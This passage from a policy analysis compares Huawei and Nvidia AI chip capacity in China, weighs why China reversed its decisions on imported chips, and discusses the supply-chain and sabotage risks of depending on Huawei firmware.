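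Huawei's chips also need more electricity than Nvidia's to do the same amount of computing. Horinger's four main buildings can supply 286 megawatts to their computers, and three were operating in November. If those three have three quarters of the capacity, the site provides about 380 H100-equivalents per megawatt. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs that draws 140 kilowatts provides about 1,300 per megawatt. China has plenty of electricity, so this matters less than the shortage of chips.

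A smaller cluster can still train a large model. On paper, Horinger could do the work of Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run in about 11 days. It would probably take longer in practice, because Huawei's software uses its chips less efficiently than Nvidia's does. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable".

DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. It still reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so DeepSeek may have to wait for some of them. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it has trained a trillion-parameter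 model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

The shortage may get worse before it improves. If Huawei had to rely entirely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could remain around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million imported H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028 or 2029.

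### Explaining the reversals

Fear of sabotage explains some of China's decisions. It fits the particularly strong advice against using the H20 for government and security work, and the removal of foreign chips from new state-funded data centres. It does not fit the reported July 2026 rule, which let companies use H200s for training, where corruption would do the most lasting damage, but favoured Chinese chips for inference. A government worried mainly about spying might prefer domestic chips for inference because companies process their customers' data at that stage.

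The cost of switching also makes it unlikely that fear of sabotage is the only motive. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the Ascend provides about 29% as much arithmetic per dollar as the B300. A company concerned only with sabotage would therefore switch if it expected to lose more than about 71% of the work on its Nvidia chips. For tasks limited by memory speed, however, the two chips offer similar value.

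Smuggled Blackwell servers were on offer in mainland China in October for more than 20 million yuan each. If such a server has eight B300s, each chip costs about $350,000 and provides only about 40% as much arithmetic per dollar as the Ascend. At these prices, a Chinese company has a commercial reason to buy from Huawei even if it trusts Nvidia completely.

An industrial-policy motive accounts for more of the sequence. A government that wants a domestic chip industry will direct customers to domestic chips wherever they are adequate, and allow imports for work those chips cannot yet do well. That fits the distinction between training and inference and the small quantities approved. It also fits an August 2025 Financial Times report, summarised by Tom's Hardware, that Chinese authorities were asking companies to justify ordering H20s instead of domestic chips.

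American export limits explain why China has few Blackwell chips and why buyers pay so much for them. They cannot directly explain why China refused most of the H200s that the United States had approved, but China also has to consider future limits. The United States blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, and the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. A planner who expects the supply to stop has good reason to keep Huawei well supplied with orders, even if China gives up a lot in the meantime.

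Bargaining explains the American reversals better than it explains China's refusal of the chips. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that resuming Nvidia sales was necessary to restart Chinese shipments of critical materials, according to SemiAnalysis. Trump announced the H200 decision after a summit with Xi. But if China had mainly wanted the chips as a concession, it would probably have accepted them. It may have refused them to show that it did not need American favours, but bargaining would then be consistent with both acceptance and refusal, so it would predict very little about China's choice.

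Industrial policy is therefore the best single explanation for China's reversals, though fear of sabotage probably explains why it treats government work more strictly. If industrial policy is the main motive, in 2027 China should admit more foreign chips for training when Huawei's memory shortage worsens, then cut imports as domestic production grows. If the main motive is fear of sabotage, a shortage should affect China's use of foreign chips much less, at least for its most important training runs.

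### Depending on Huawei

A cluster that uses Huawei's accelerators, network and software gets most of its critical updates from one company. Anyone who stole Huawei's signing key or broke into its build system could threaten many Chinese clusters at once. The leaked NSA catalogue shows that American intelligence services have tried to get into Huawei products before.

An American saboteur would also have less reason to limit an attack on Chinese hardware. A malicious Nvidia update could harm American companies if it spread beyond its targets, but few American or allied data centres use Huawei's Ascend chips. Altered Ascend firmware could therefore attack every machine it reached with little risk to the United States or its allies. Breaking into Huawei would be harder than asking an American supplier for help, but it would not put an American vendor's reputation at risk.

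Domestic firmware also poses a risk because it is less tested. Nvidia's customers and independent researchers around the world look for flaws in its products, while Huawei's Ascend accelerators have fewer users outside China. British inspectors found many flaws in Huawei's telecoms equipment. Ascend firmware may not be as poor, but those findings are a reason not to assume that domestic firmware is secure.

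Weaker chips could also make sabotage harder to notice, because a cluster needs more of them and so may have more ordinary faults. Matching the arithmetic throughput of Meta's 16,384 H100s would take about 33,000 Ascend 950DTs. If each failed as often as Meta's GPUs did, the training run would stop about twice as often. With the same save and restart times as in the earlier example, faults would take up about 26% of training time instead of 16%. Huawei does not appear to have published comparable failure rates, so the true share could be higher or lower.

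China could spread the risk by using accelerators from Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba as well as Huawei. Separate designs and signing keys would prevent one malicious update from reaching every cluster. But these companies compete with Huawei for scarce Chinese-made memory, most of which comes from a single manufacturer, CXMT, so a failure or compromise at CXMT could affect all of them. Developers would also have to adapt their software to each design, taking engineering time that China's AI companies already need to get their models running on Huawei's chips.
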